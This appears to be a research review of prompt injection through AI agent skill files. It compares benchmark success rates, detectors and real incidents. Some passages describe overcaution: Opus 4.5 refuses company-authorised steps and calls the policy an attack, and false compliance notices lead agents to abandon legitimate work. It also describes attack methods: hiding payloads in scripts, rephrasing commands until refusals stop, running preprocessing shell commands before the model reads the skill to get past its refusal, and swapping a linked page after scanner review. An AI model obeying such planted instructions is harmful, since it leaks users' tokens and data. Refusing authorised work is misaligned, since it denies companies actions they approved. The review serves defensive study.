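The two sets of commands call for different actions as well as differing in harm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harm. Some of the obvious injections also hide the damage in a script, but that doesn't explain the small difference in success rates. In a separate comparison limited to commands written out in full, the rates were 53.7 percent for obvious injections and 53.8 percent for contextual ones.

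*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, offers more support for harm as a cue. It contains 155 attacks on 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request is always harmless, and the malicious material is in a skill or in files around it, such as helper scripts, policy notes and stored memories. For each attack, a program checks the run's results for evidence of one particular unsafe act.

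Across nine combinations of model and agent software, attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, at 15.5 percent, and most often against GLM-5.1 in Codex, at 50.3 percent. The software made a large difference for GLM-5.1, as attacks against it succeeded only 33.5 percent of the time in Claude Code.

Attacks that misled the agent with false context, such as a poisoned reference document, succeeded 58.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 19.2 percent for attacks that tampered with the programs the agent runs. Jin and colleagues infer that agents are more cautious about changes to running code than about misleading information. This is plausible, but they didn't compare attacks that differed only in this respect. In some of the tampering cases with GPT-5.5, the provider's safety system stopped the run, so the agent's caution doesn't account for the whole difference.

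### Relevance to the task

Recent agents seem to check whether a command serves the user's task. *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 inspected code added to skills and rejected actions unrelated to the request. In one run, the agent created the calendar event the user wanted, then read a maintenance script that would have deleted an unrelated file, and refused to run it.

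Sonnet 5.5 expressed suspicion in 50.4 percent of 250 runs with one existing attack method and in 56.0 percent of 250 runs with another. When the added code also did something useful for the task, it expressed suspicion in 6.0 percent of runs. The skills differed in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to the code's usefulness alone.

Schmotz and colleagues tested a command at the same place in the same skill with four different user requests and found no statistically significant difference in its success. This may be compatible with the findings on Sonnet 5.5, despite the apparent contradiction. A command to delete a user's files is unrelated to nearly any request about spreadsheets, so changing the request would hardly change how badly the command fits.

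Agents also struggle with irrelevant instructions that nobody meant as an attack. *No More, No Less* (2026) examines whether terminal agents can use helpful cues they come across while ignoring irrelevant directives. It tests six prompt injection defences on three agents. The defences that only marked outside text or added reminders preserved more of the agents' performance but did less to stop them from following irrelevant directives. A defence that relies on the model to judge relevance works only if the model can tell useful cues from irrelevant directives.

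A command that doesn't fit the task can also fail without arousing suspicion, because the agent doesn't treat it as relevant. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calls this incidental bypass. Lower compliance with unrelated commands is therefore weak evidence that agents recognise them as attacks.

### Code in view or in a script

Hiding an action in a script makes an attack more likely to succeed. Schmotz and colleagues compared commands written out in SKILL.md with commands that told the agent to run a script from the skill's folder:

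| Type of injection | Written out | In a script | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 53.8% | 71.8% | 18.0 |
| Obvious | 53.7% | 62.8% | 9.1 |

The agent had often run the script without reading it. The paper's text gives the average increase as over 30 points, but its table contradicts that figure.

Moving the code into a script also made the command the agent sees shorter and blander, which may explain some of the increase. A written-out command to back up a presentation has to include the server's address and the upload instruction, whereas the scripted version only asks the agent to run a backup script.

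Agents that open a script can react strongly to what they find. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, Sonnet 5.5 inspected the added code in about 52 percent of runs with the two existing methods, and it expressed suspicion in a similar share. With the more useful code, it inspected the source in only 5.6 percent of runs, so it evidently does not always read code before running it.

Failure to check also seems to be the main remaining weakness of Opus 4.6. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the cause of each successful attack, citing evidence from the run. It attributed 20 of the 21 successes against Opus 4.6 to a missing check or confirmation, and one to a misjudgement of what to trust. It attributed 43 of the 65 successes against GPT-5.5 in Codex to such misjudgements. These labels are one model's interpretation of the runs, not experimental results.

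### An unfamiliar destination

None of these studies varied only the address a command sends data to, so the evidence that agents consider the address comes from their explanations. When Schmotz and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 whether a document-editing skill with a planted backup command was safe, one of its objections was that the server was not a recognised backup service.

An agent that mentions an unfamiliar server when asked about safety may still send data there during a task. SkillSafetyBench has four cases that involve outside destinations, and the attacks succeeded in 17 of the 36 runs across the nine combinations. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of these four cases, but in only one of the other 23 cases where the attack aimed to corrupt or leak the agent's output. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. A better test would keep the command the same and change only the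 address, from the company's own domain to a stranger's.

### Urgency, authority and phrasing

Emphasizing a command can make an agent less likely to obey it. In MCPTox, marking a payload as important made Claude 3.7 Sonnet much less likely to comply. Sakib and colleagues likewise found that removing urgency or justification from their payload raised its success rate.

In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, a June 2026 follow-up to Skill-Inject, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues kept the malicious action but changed how it was presented. They observed that Skill-Inject's commands tend to open with a word that draws attention to them. They translated the skill, including its command, into Spanish or Japanese. They also had a language model search for other presentations, and in 50 rounds it found three that made the command look like a normal part of how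 skills are organised.

The original commands succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 55.8 percent of 43 pairs of command and task. The figure rose to 81.4 percent when a pair counted as a success if any version of its command succeeded. That increase exaggerates the effect of phrasing, because the attacker gets several attempts and because Fujinuma and colleagues had selected pairs on which the discovered phrasings did well. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since a version had to succeed in at least two of three runs to count. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes refused an action under one wording of the command but performed it under another.

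False signs of authority may matter less than one would expect. In 15 SkillSafetyBench cases, supporting files reinforced the attack, for example by suggesting that someone had already reviewed and approved it. An average of 7.7 of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 in Codex with the files in place, and eight succeeded when Jin and colleagues removed the files but left the skill's text. Elsewhere they suggest that agents are especially vulnerable when several sources agree, because such attacks succeeded in 31 of 45 runs. The removal test is small, but it is more direct evidence and doesn't support that explanation.

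### Position in the file

Schmotz and colleagues conclude that a command's success varies mainly with its position in the skill file. They tested 36 obvious injections at five different lines. Against GPT-5.2, 38.9 percent of the commands succeeded at least once, roughly twice the 18.3 percent success rate in single runs. Against Sonnet 4.5, 66.7 percent succeeded at least once, compared with 46.3 percent in single runs. The two rates differed by only a few points for Opus 4.5 and not at all for Haiku 4.5.

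A command is more likely to succeed at least once in five attempts than in one, even if its position makes no difference. If every command had an independent 18.3 percent chance of success in each run, about 64 percent would succeed at least once in five runs, well above the share observed for GPT-5.2. The experiment lacked a comparison in which each command ran five times at the same line. The single-run figures also come from a different set of injections and a different judge.

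A command's position may still matter, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Guo and colleagues found almost no difference for GPT-5.4 between commands at the start and at the end of ordinary coding files.

A skill's length is no better a predictor. Four of the five shortest skills in Skill-Inject had no successful attacks. Two of the longest, for documents and presentations, had the highest attack success rates, at about 45 percent, but another long skill, with 87,000 characters, had none. Schmotz and colleagues point out that the skills contained different injections, so these figures can't isolate the effect of length.

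### What the system prompt says

The policies in Skill-Inject are the most direct test of whether an agent pays attention to authorisation, because the command itself stays the same. These are the percentages of contextual injections carried out:

| Model | No policy | Authorised | Warned against | Authorised minus warned, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6 | 74.8 | 45.3 | +29.5 |
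| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 85.6 | 56.8 | +28.8 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 53.2 | 25.9 | +27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 68.3 | 42.4 | +25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7 | 57.6 | 33.1 | +24.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7 | 68.3 | 47.5 | +20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 58.3 | 41.0 | +17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | +15.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 | +9.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 | +6.4 |
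| Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 | −5.8 |

An agent that followed the policies perfectly would score 100 in the last column, and none of the models reaches 30. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash score highest, but they are also among the models that obeyed the most attacks. The Claude models obeyed fewer attacks but distinguished least between authorised and forbidden actions.

A warning lowered compliance for 10 of the 11 models, and average compliance fell from 42.5 to 30.3 percent. Opus 4.5's compliance fell from 26.6 to 7.2 percent. Gemini 3 Flash still carried out more than half of the forbidden actions even with the warning.

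Making a warning more specific may add little protection. In the study by Fujinuma and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 36.0 percent of planted commands without a warning, 26.6 percent with a general policy of 48 rules, and 23.0 percent with a policy that warned of the exact action the attacker wanted. Neither policy reduced the share of user tasks that Sonnet 4.5 completed.

In a similar test, Jin and colleagues gave trusted safety guidance to GPT-5.4 in Codex. Successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 in 60 cases, but fully completed tasks also fell, from 20 to 15. Three runs without the guidance had produced 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks, so the drop in attacks is probably more than chance. The guidance told the agent to stop and ask the user whenever one of its checks raised a doubt, which may have left some tasks unfinished.

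### When an authorisation looks like an attack

Opus 4.5 carried out only two of 139 contextual injections when the system prompt authorised them, fewer than when the prompt warned against them. In one case, the user asked for a new code repository, and a skill's instruction added a step that registered a backup location. The company's security policy approved this step. Opus 4.5 created the repository but skipped the step, and told the user that both the instruction and the policy were malicious text made to look authoritative.

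The policy's framing may partly explain why Opus 4.5 complied less with an authorisation. The policy was presented as a system administrator's security protocol, included a statement that some necessary actions might seem ambiguous, and ended with an order to comply. But the warning was framed the same way, so the framing can't fully explain the difference.

The authorisation differed by approving the exact action the skill requested. When Schmotz and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to assess the backup skill, it cited the appearance of the same server address in the skill and the system prompt as evidence of an attack. The researchers suggest that pressing the model to trust the action made it more suspicious, and note Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 strongly resists harmful requests in system prompts. Several other headings and endings for the policy did not reliably help.

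This caution has some basis, since attackers do forge authorisations. But companies are supposed to state their rules in the system prompt. A company that required these backups would have got almost none of them, and the agent would have told its employees that the policy was an attack. Opus 4.5 also completed fewer of the users' own tasks with the authorisation (87.0 percent) than without a policy (96.1 percent).

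The authorisation also lowered compliance by about nine points for GPT-5.2, by six for GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly for Sonnet 4.5. Schmotz and colleagues explain only the result for Opus 4.5. The later studies by Jin, Hao and their colleagues tested newer Claude models but no authorising policies, so they don't show whether the problem persists.

### False warnings and false alarms

An attacker can exploit an agent's caution to stop legitimate work. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false notices of a compliance hold in documents, notes and other untrusted text. The official records showed no such hold, so the agent should have checked them and continued. The study measures how often an agent abandoned one of 51 tasks that it completed when there was no notice:

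| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that puts caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to stop with a false notice under the ordinary prompt and the easiest under the cautious one. Without a false notice, it completed 96 percent of the tasks under both prompts, so a company that tested the cautious prompt only on tasks without false notices would have seen no problem. On those same tasks, the cautious prompt lowered GPT-5.4's completion rate from 88 to 71 percent.

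Xiao also tested whether agents react to danger itself or to warning language. In seven document tasks with a real legal hold, DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped when the text used warning language and never when it only stated the facts. The differences for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. In a set of publishing tasks, the difference disappeared for DeepSeek V4 Pro and reversed for Gemini 3 Flash. Warning language can strongly affect an agent in some settings, but these small samples don't establish a general rule.

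Caution interfered less with the agents' work when they had a way to check warnings. Xiao labelled each source by how much to trust it and told the agents to compare warnings with official records. On 15 document tasks with false notices, completion rose from 13 percent with the cautious prompt to 100 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 33 to 73 percent for GPT-5.4. However, the labels were always accurate, and an agent in real use couldn't count on that.

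Separate programs that scan text for injections raise false alarms too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports false alarm rates from zero to over 90 percent on harmless tool outputs. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1 percent of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1 percent of the tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password. The detector flagged only 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages, so testing it on those would have greatly understated its false alarm rate on tool outputs.

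### Harm, mismatch and missing authorisation

An agent can see destructive actions, code unrelated to the task and alarming language in what it reads, but to detect missing authorisation it has to notice that nobody with authority approved the action. One would therefore expect agents to react more reliably to signs of harm or mismatch than to missing authorisation.

Some results from SkillSafetyBench fit this expectation. Across the nine combinations, attacks that sought a destructive or sensitive action succeeded in 10 of 36 runs. Attacks that faked an approval or falsely claimed authority succeeded in 27 of 54, and attacks that widened the scope of the job or weakened its safety rules succeeded in 38 of 45. Each group contains only four to six cases, so the choice of cases could account for much of the difference.

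Skill-Inject allows a more direct test of whether agents notice missing authorisation. If they did, they would obey contextual commands much less often without a policy than with one that authorised the action. The 11 models obeyed an average of 42.5 percent without a policy and 48.4 percent with one, a difference of only about six points. The four Gemini models showed a larger difference, of 18 to 22 points, but still carried out between 37 and 68 percent of the commands that nobody had authorised.

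On the same benchmark, evident harm was associated with a drop in compliance of only three percentage points among the eight models tested on both kinds of injection. An explicit warning that the company prohibited the action lowered compliance more, by about 15 points, from 41.1 to 26.4 percent. Agents responded least consistently when the company had said nothing.

The newer agents may fit the generalisation better. Sonnet 5.5 often rejected code that had nothing to do with the task, and Opus 4.6 resisted most of the attacks in SkillSafetyBench. But neither study included company-approved versions of the same commands, so the results don't show whether the agents noticed missing authorisation or simply refused anything unusual.

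## When an agent does not comply, has it detected the attack?

OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out the fewest planted commands of any model in Skill-Inject, but it also completed the fewest of the users' tasks. Schmotz and colleagues explain that many of the skill files were too long for GPT-4's context, so it missed the planted commands along with the legitimate instructions, rather than recognising the commands as attacks.

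An agent that doesn't carry out a planted command may never have read it, may have read it and ignored it, may have tried to obey and failed, or may have refused. Only a refusal is good evidence that the agent detected an attack, but all four outcomes lower the attack success rate equally.

### Commands that agents read but did not carry out

Guo and colleagues excluded unread payloads from their tool-use tests and then sorted the remaining failures for two models:

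| What the agent did | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the payload | 81.3% | 66.8% |
| Refused it | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| Tried and failed | 18.0% | 0.0% |

These are shares of the failures only, and far more payloads failed against GPT-5.4, which carried out 0.3 percent of those it read, compared with 43.6 percent for GPT-4o. Combining the two sets of figures gives rough counts for every 1,000 payloads read. GPT-4o carries out 436, tries and fails to carry out 102, ignores 459 and openly refuses 4. GPT-5.4 carries out 3, ignores 666 and openly refuses 331. GPT-5.4 therefore carries out or attempts about 535 fewer payloads than GPT-4o. It openly refuses about 330 more and ignores about 200 more.

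Guo and colleagues conclude that injections fail more often because the agent ignores them than because a safety mechanism rejects them. Their figures support the claim about ignoring better than the claim about rejection, since an agent can recognise an attack without mentioning it. OpenAI's original instruction hierarchy training and its current rules both favour ignoring some injected commands, so GPT-5.4 may be doing what OpenAI intended when it doesn't mention an injection. The model may also have given the payload no weight at all, and its response would look the same either way.

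Guo and colleagues count a refusal whenever the agent explicitly flags or rejects the payload, so not every refusal warns the user. Even so, 33.2 percent is high compared with MCPTox, where every model explicitly refused fewer than 3 percent of the attacks.

### Off-task commands and failed attempts

An agent can openly decline a command without considering it dangerous. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), a malicious skill asked agents to run a preparatory step before building a web app. The study sorted the failed attacks by whether the agent called the step unsafe and declined it, mentioned it and moved on, or never mentioned it. Qwen declined the step because it had nothing to do with building the app in 74 runs, about 10 percent of the failed attacks on Qwen. Gemini did this in none of the 111 failed attacks on it. For both agents, most of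 the failed attacks failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

An agent that declines a command because it seems irrelevant may be less wary of a version that looks relevant. Hao and colleagues saw this with Sonnet 5.5 in their experiments.

Non-compliance is least reassuring when the agent tries to carry out the attack and fails, because it has already been deceived. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (2026) studied skills that contain no malicious code, only prose that leads the agent to write it. Some of these attacks failed because the model accepted the instructions but couldn't turn the vague prose into working code, so a model that was better at programming might have succeeded.

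Other attacks in the same study failed because the model detected them. One skill was described as loading feature flags, the settings that turn parts of a program on and off. The model recognized that the code it was about to write would download a program from an outside address and immediately run it. It called the request an attempt to trick it and stopped. An attack success rate would count both this refusal and the botched code as failed attacks.

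### How stable is a failure?

*SkillJect* reports that malicious skills collected from public sources rarely achieved their aim against four agents, which rejected or ignored most of them. The researchers' own attacks show that this behavior may offer little protection.

The study's simplest attack inserted malicious commands directly into SKILL.md, and its success rate was zero against all ten models tested. This may not show that the models resisted the attack, because the study defines success as running a hidden helper script, and this attack had none. If the researchers applied the same definition to it, it could not have scored above zero.

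The automated attack included a helper script that the agent was instructed to run. After each failed attempt, a program checked whether the agent had refused the instruction or ignored it. The program made refused instructions sound more routine and ignored ones more prominent. Against GLM-4.7, this feedback reduced the share of failed attacks from 19.5 to 2.8 percent.

The helper script contained the same harmful code throughout, so most of the failures that disappeared must have depended on how the skill presented the script rather than on a stable judgement about what the script did.

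### What models say when asked

Models are much better at identifying malicious skills when someone asks them directly. Schmotz and colleagues gave seven models the text of a skill and any scripts that came with it, and asked whether they would recommend using it. The models had to answer yes or no, even if they were unsure, and then explain. The last column shows how often the same models, working as agents without a company policy, carried out contextual injections:

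| Model | Clean skills recommended | Injected skills recommended | Injections carried out as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 97.1% | 4.4% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 95.6% | 7.4% | 59.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 91.2% | 10.3% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 10.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 97.1% | 16.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.1% | 17.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 98.5% | 35.3% | 57.6% |

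The models recommended between 88 and 99 percent of the clean skills, so they weren't simply rejecting everything. Yet every model carried out a larger share of injections than it approved when screening. GPT-5.2-Codex was one of the best at screening but also one of the most likely to carry out injections. Gemini 3 Pro approved more than twice as many injected skills as GPT-5.2-Codex but carried out fewer injections.

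But the two tests did not use matching sets. The agents faced 139 pairs of injection and task. The screening percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 68, which suggests that the screeners judged 68 skills, and the paper doesn't match these to the 139 pairs. The agent results are for commands written in the body of a skill, whereas at least one of the screened skills had its upload code in a script. An agent may also have finished a task without reading the payload, while the screeners' input always included it.

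These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it for GPT-5.2-Codex. It would have approved about 5 of 68 injected skills and carried out 83 of 139 injections, and those 5 skills could hardly account for all 83. The evidence is weaker for Opus 4.5, which would have approved 3 skills and carried out 37 injections.

The gap between screening and execution also appears when the company has authorised the action. Sonnet 4.5 recommended none of the injected skills when screening them, but carried out 30.9 percent of the injections as an agent. GPT-5.2-Codex recommended 4.4 percent and carried out 53.2 percent. Gemini 3 Pro was more consistent, at 63.2 and 68.3 percent. For some models, a low approval rate in screening is therefore a poor predictor of how they will act as agents, whether the action is forbidden or allowed.

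### Why the same model gives different answers

The model can tell from the screening question that safety is at issue. An agent asked to change the title of slide 3 gets no such hint, and it is reading the skill to learn how to make the change. The planted line may also be a tiny part of what it reads. The presentation skill in Skill-Inject, for example, is about 253,000 characters long.

The screener also receives the scripts, which an agent may run without opening. This difference can't explain the gap for commands written in the body, provided the agent read them. The forced choice may also matter, because an unsure screener can answer no with little consequence, whereas an agent that skips a step may leave the user's task unfinished.

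Schmotz and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, but an experiment in *SkillJect* gives some support to the idea that prompting an agent about safety makes a difference. The experiment instructed an agent running GLM-4.7 to read every script in full before running it and to refuse if it found anything harmful. With the same user tasks and skills, the average attack success rate fell from 97.3 to 48.3 percent, so the model could recognise that many of the scripts it had been running were harmful.

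The warning's effect depended heavily on the type of attack. The attack success rate fell from 98 to 10 percent for scripts that leaked information, but only from 98 to 77 percent for scripts that changed files without permission. The warning listed the harmful patterns to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have noticed if the researchers had only asked it to be careful.

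A model may identify an attack and still approve the skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) proposes extra instructions for SkillVetter, a protocol that agents follow to audit skills, to stop them from excusing attacks they have already found. The excuses include that the skill contains no executable code, that the deception only affects output quality, that the harm comes at a later step, and that the skill would be acceptable once someone removed the attack. Whether an agent complies therefore doesn't prove whether it noticed the attack.

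### Agents that named the attack

Some agents recognise a malicious skill while working and say so. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes tests with Clawsights, a real skill that offered to rank people by how much they used Claude Code. The skill instructed the agent to collect the user's GitHub access token, which can open private code repositories, and send it with a usage report to the skill's website. The researchers changed the destination to their own server and left the rest of the skill unchanged.

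Claude Code with Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning level, identified the skill as malicious, described the attempted theft and refused to run it. This is better evidence of detection than a low attack success rate, because the agent correctly explained what was wrong.

Datadog Security Labs reports that in later tests with the newer Opus 4.7, Claude Code consistently ran the same modified skill without identifying the theft. The post doesn't give the number of runs or say whether Opus 4.7 had the same reasoning setting, and it warns against treating the result as a general fact about the model. Still, a user who had seen Opus 4.6 refuse would have had no reason to expect Opus 4.7 to run the skill.

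An agent can also be wrong when it says it has refused. Datadog Security Labs found that Claude Code declined to run a skill whose commands had run before the model read it.

Skill-Inject contains a different kind of mistake, a false alarm under the benchmark's own rules. While setting up a code repository, Opus 4.5 skipped the approved backup step, named the outside address, warned that the step could expose the user's code, and called the instruction a prompt injection attack. This clear and specific warning is the best example of reporting that Schmotz and colleagues print.

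When Opus 4.5 screened the document-editing skill, it also objected that the backup instruction was buried among ordinary workflow steps and that the script uploaded files without asking the user. Both are sensible reasons for suspicion, but neither shows whether the company had approved the upload.

### What a silent agent leaves behind

If an agent ignores a malicious skill but doesn't report it, the skill stays installed. The agent may open it again for a different task, or the user may switch to a model that obeys it.

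Suppose an agent carries out a skill's payload in 5 percent of the tasks for which it opens the skill, and says nothing in the rest. Over 20 tasks, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Now suppose a second agent also complies in 5 percent of tasks but reports the attack in another 45 percent, and the user removes the skill after the first report. The attack now succeeds only if the agent complies before it reports the attack, and the chance of that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10 percent, no matter how many tasks follow.

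A benchmark that measures only success rates would give both agents 5 percent. The calculation is simplified because it treats each task as an independent chance. An agent that behaves the same way every time, as Opus 4.7 did with Clawsights, might never report the skill.

A report can also protect other people, because the user can alert the marketplace or the company's security staff. A useful report names the skill and the action it tried to trigger. A vague remark that some instructions looked suspicious might leave the user unsure which of 20 skills to remove. False reports also do harm, since a user who removes a legitimate skill loses its functions and may take the next warning less seriously.

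### Attention inside the model

When an agent says nothing, researchers can look for signs of the attack inside the model. In RouteGuard, Xiao and colleagues turned the shift in attention that they had observed during successful skill attacks into a detector. It examines a skill before any agent uses it, in these steps:

1. It divides SKILL.md into chunks, with the metadata in a chunk of its own.
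2. It gives a model the system instructions, the user's request, the skill and a short prompt, such as one about whether to use the skill. It repeats this with several prompts.
3. At each layer of the model, it measures how much attention the response pays to each chunk.
4. It also compares the model's internal representation of the response with its representations of the chunks and of the trusted instructions.
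5. A classifier combines the two kinds of evidence into a risk score.

The attention score for a layer is *z*(*U*) + *z*(*M*) − *z*(*E*), where *U* is the attention on the chunk that receives the most, *M* is its lead over the next chunk, *E* measures how evenly the attention is spread, and *z* puts the three on a common scale. The score is high when one chunk of the skill receives much more attention than the others. The second measure is the similarity between the response and a chunk, minus the similarity between the response and the trusted instructions. It is high when the response is closer to the skill's text than to what the user and developer asked for.

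Xiao and colleagues tested the detector with two models whose internals can be inspected, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Skill-Inject as a whole, it flagged 42 percent of the poisoned skills, and 80 percent of the skills it flagged were poisoned. It did better on a subset designed to compare payloads in the description with payloads elsewhere in the file, where it flagged 64 percent of the poisoned skills and 93 percent of its flags were correct. On a collection of real malicious skills, it flagged 58 percent of them, and 64 percent of its flags were correct.

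The paper's main result is an F1 score of 0.88 on that subset. F1 combines the share of poisoned skills that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and the published shares give only about 0.76. Averaging over repeated runs can't explain the gap, because it could only lower the reported score. The version of the detector that used attention alone also scored 0.76, so adding the second kind of evidence seems not to have helped on this subset. The results for two different collections of real skills are identical to four decimal places, apart from RouteGuard's F1 score, which suggests a copying error.

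The detector's accuracy is therefore uncertain, but the attention measurements may help explain why attacks fail. Xiao and colleagues sorted cases into five groups by how much the attack shifted the model's attention. In the group with the smallest shifts, 25 percent of outputs followed the attacker's goal. The rates in the next three groups were 42, 67 and 58 percent, and the rate in the group with the largest shifts was 100 percent. Attacks thus failed most often when the planted text drew little extra attention, which fits the idea that many payloads fail because the model overlooks them rather than because it considers and rejects them.

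However, the rates could come from as few as a dozen cases in each group, and Xiao and colleagues did not compare payloads that the model ignored with payloads it refused. A model presumably has to attend to a command before refusing it, so attention alone may not distinguish refusal from obedience. The shift shows that the planted text influences the response, but not that the model has recognised the text as an attack.

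The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of Claude or GPT models don't have. They could run the detector on an open model instead, but it would then measure that model's reaction to the skill, not their agent's. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), which also uses attention to find malicious skills, likewise assumes that the defender has no control over the agent's main model. It focuses on malicious instructions and leaves most attacks through executable code to other tools, so it probably would not catch a bland instruction to run a harmful script.

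### An attack or a test?

A model may also refuse a planted command because it suspects that researchers are testing it. None of these studies separates recognising an attack from recognising a test.

The difference matters because a benchmark can contain signs that a real attack would lack, such as an invented server address or a strange line in an otherwise polished skill. A model that reacts to those signs would look safer in the benchmark than it is in use. A model could also look less safe than it is, if it carries out a harmful command because it has concluded that the files aren't real.

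The published transcripts are only weak evidence of whether Opus 4.5 detected an attack or suspected a test. Its explanations mentioned prompt injection and stolen data but not a test, though a model may not mention everything that affects its behaviour. It also recommended 97.1 percent of the clean skills, so the screening question alone didn't make it suspicious, but it could still have reacted to something artificial in the injected text.

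Datadog partly avoids this problem by using a real malicious skill, which its author wrote to deceive actual users. But the researchers ran the skill themselves and changed the destination, so the environment may still have looked like a test. Researchers could separate the two explanations by placing the same payload in environments that differ only in how realistic they appear. If the agent refused in the obviously artificial ones and complied in the convincing ones, its refusals would be weak evidence of how it would treat a real attack.

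## Can the agent's own judgement serve as the defence?

An agent's judgement is a useful defence, but it isn't enough on its own. Even if agents responded to real attacks exactly as they respond to tests, attackers could try again with different wording, and some attacks cause harm before the model has read anything. The other available checks also have gaps, and they offer little protection against a few kinds of attack.

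### Attackers who try more than once

Every user who installs a malicious skill gives its payload another chance to work, and its author can publish as many versions as they like. The success rate for a single attempt therefore understates what a persistent attacker can achieve.

Schmotz and colleagues tested 36 obvious injections several times each, varying the skill, the line and the user's task, and counted an injection as successful if the agent carried it out at least once. By this measure, 72.2 percent succeeded against GPT-5.2-Codex, compared with 42.7 percent in single attempts. The rate rose from 62.2 to 83.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 15.9 to 16.7 percent for Opus 4.5. The single-attempt rates come from a larger set of 82 injections, so these increases are approximate.

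Opus 4.5 probably carried out the same few injected commands nearly every time and the others almost never. If every injection had an independent 15.9 percent chance of working in each of five runs, about 21 of the 36 would have worked at least once, but only 6 did. An attacker would therefore gain little by repeating a failed command, but a command that had worked once would probably keep working.

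A model's resistance to fixed injection templates is poor evidence that it can resist an attacker who adapts the wording. The attacker that Guo and colleagues trained succeeded in 33.3 percent of cases against GPT-5.4, while fixed templates always failed. GPT-5.4 completed 88.9 percent of the users' tasks during these attacks, the same as without them, so the quality of its work would not have alerted anyone. The payloads were in material such as web pages and emails, and nobody has run the same test with skill metadata.

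### Commands that run before the model reads the skill

The model's judgement can't prevent harm from the commands that Claude Code runs while preparing a skill's body. These commands have ordinary uses, such as inserting the latest comments on a piece of code so that the model doesn't have to fetch them.

Datadog Security Labs used this feature to get past Opus 4.6's refusal to run Clawsights, the skill that steals GitHub access tokens. The researchers moved the theft into commands that run during preparation and added a metadata line requesting advance permission for all shell commands. Claude Code ran the commands before passing the rest of the skill to the model, which then replied that it would not run the skill. The model acknowledged what had happened only after the researchers pointed it out.

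Claude Code also loads skills from the folder of a project the user has marked as trusted, and from folders nested inside it. A downloaded project can therefore bring its own skills, even if the victim has installed nothing from a marketplace. A user who checks only their personal skills folder will miss them.

Administrators can turn the feature off for skills from users, projects and plugins with a setting called `disableSkillShellExecution`. This closes the gap regardless of how well the model judges skills, but it also breaks harmless skills that rely on the feature.

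### Content that changes after the review

A review can also fail because the attacker changes something after the review. In June 2026 the security firm AIR put a fake skill in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). The skill told agents to install a software kit for Stitch, a Google product, by following the instructions on an outside web page.

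That page belonged to AIR. According to The Hacker News (2026), it led to the genuine Stitch documentation at first, and scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, among others, cleared the skill. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one containing instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

AIR, which sells security products, says that by its own count the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the skill's submission, its review and the file on GitHub. Those records support AIR's account of how the skill got through, but they can't confirm how many agents it reached.

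Unlike the scanners, the agents read the replacement page and could have refused. But the skill had told them to follow that page, and running a script is a normal way to install software. AIR counted agents by the emails it received, so its figure leaves out any that declined and can't be used to calculate a success rate. OpenAI reported that about one indirect attack in 480 succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. If that low rate applied to a malicious skill that 26,000 agents read, the skill would still compromise more than 50 of them.

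Criminals have made similar changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although this figure doesn't measure the number of victims.

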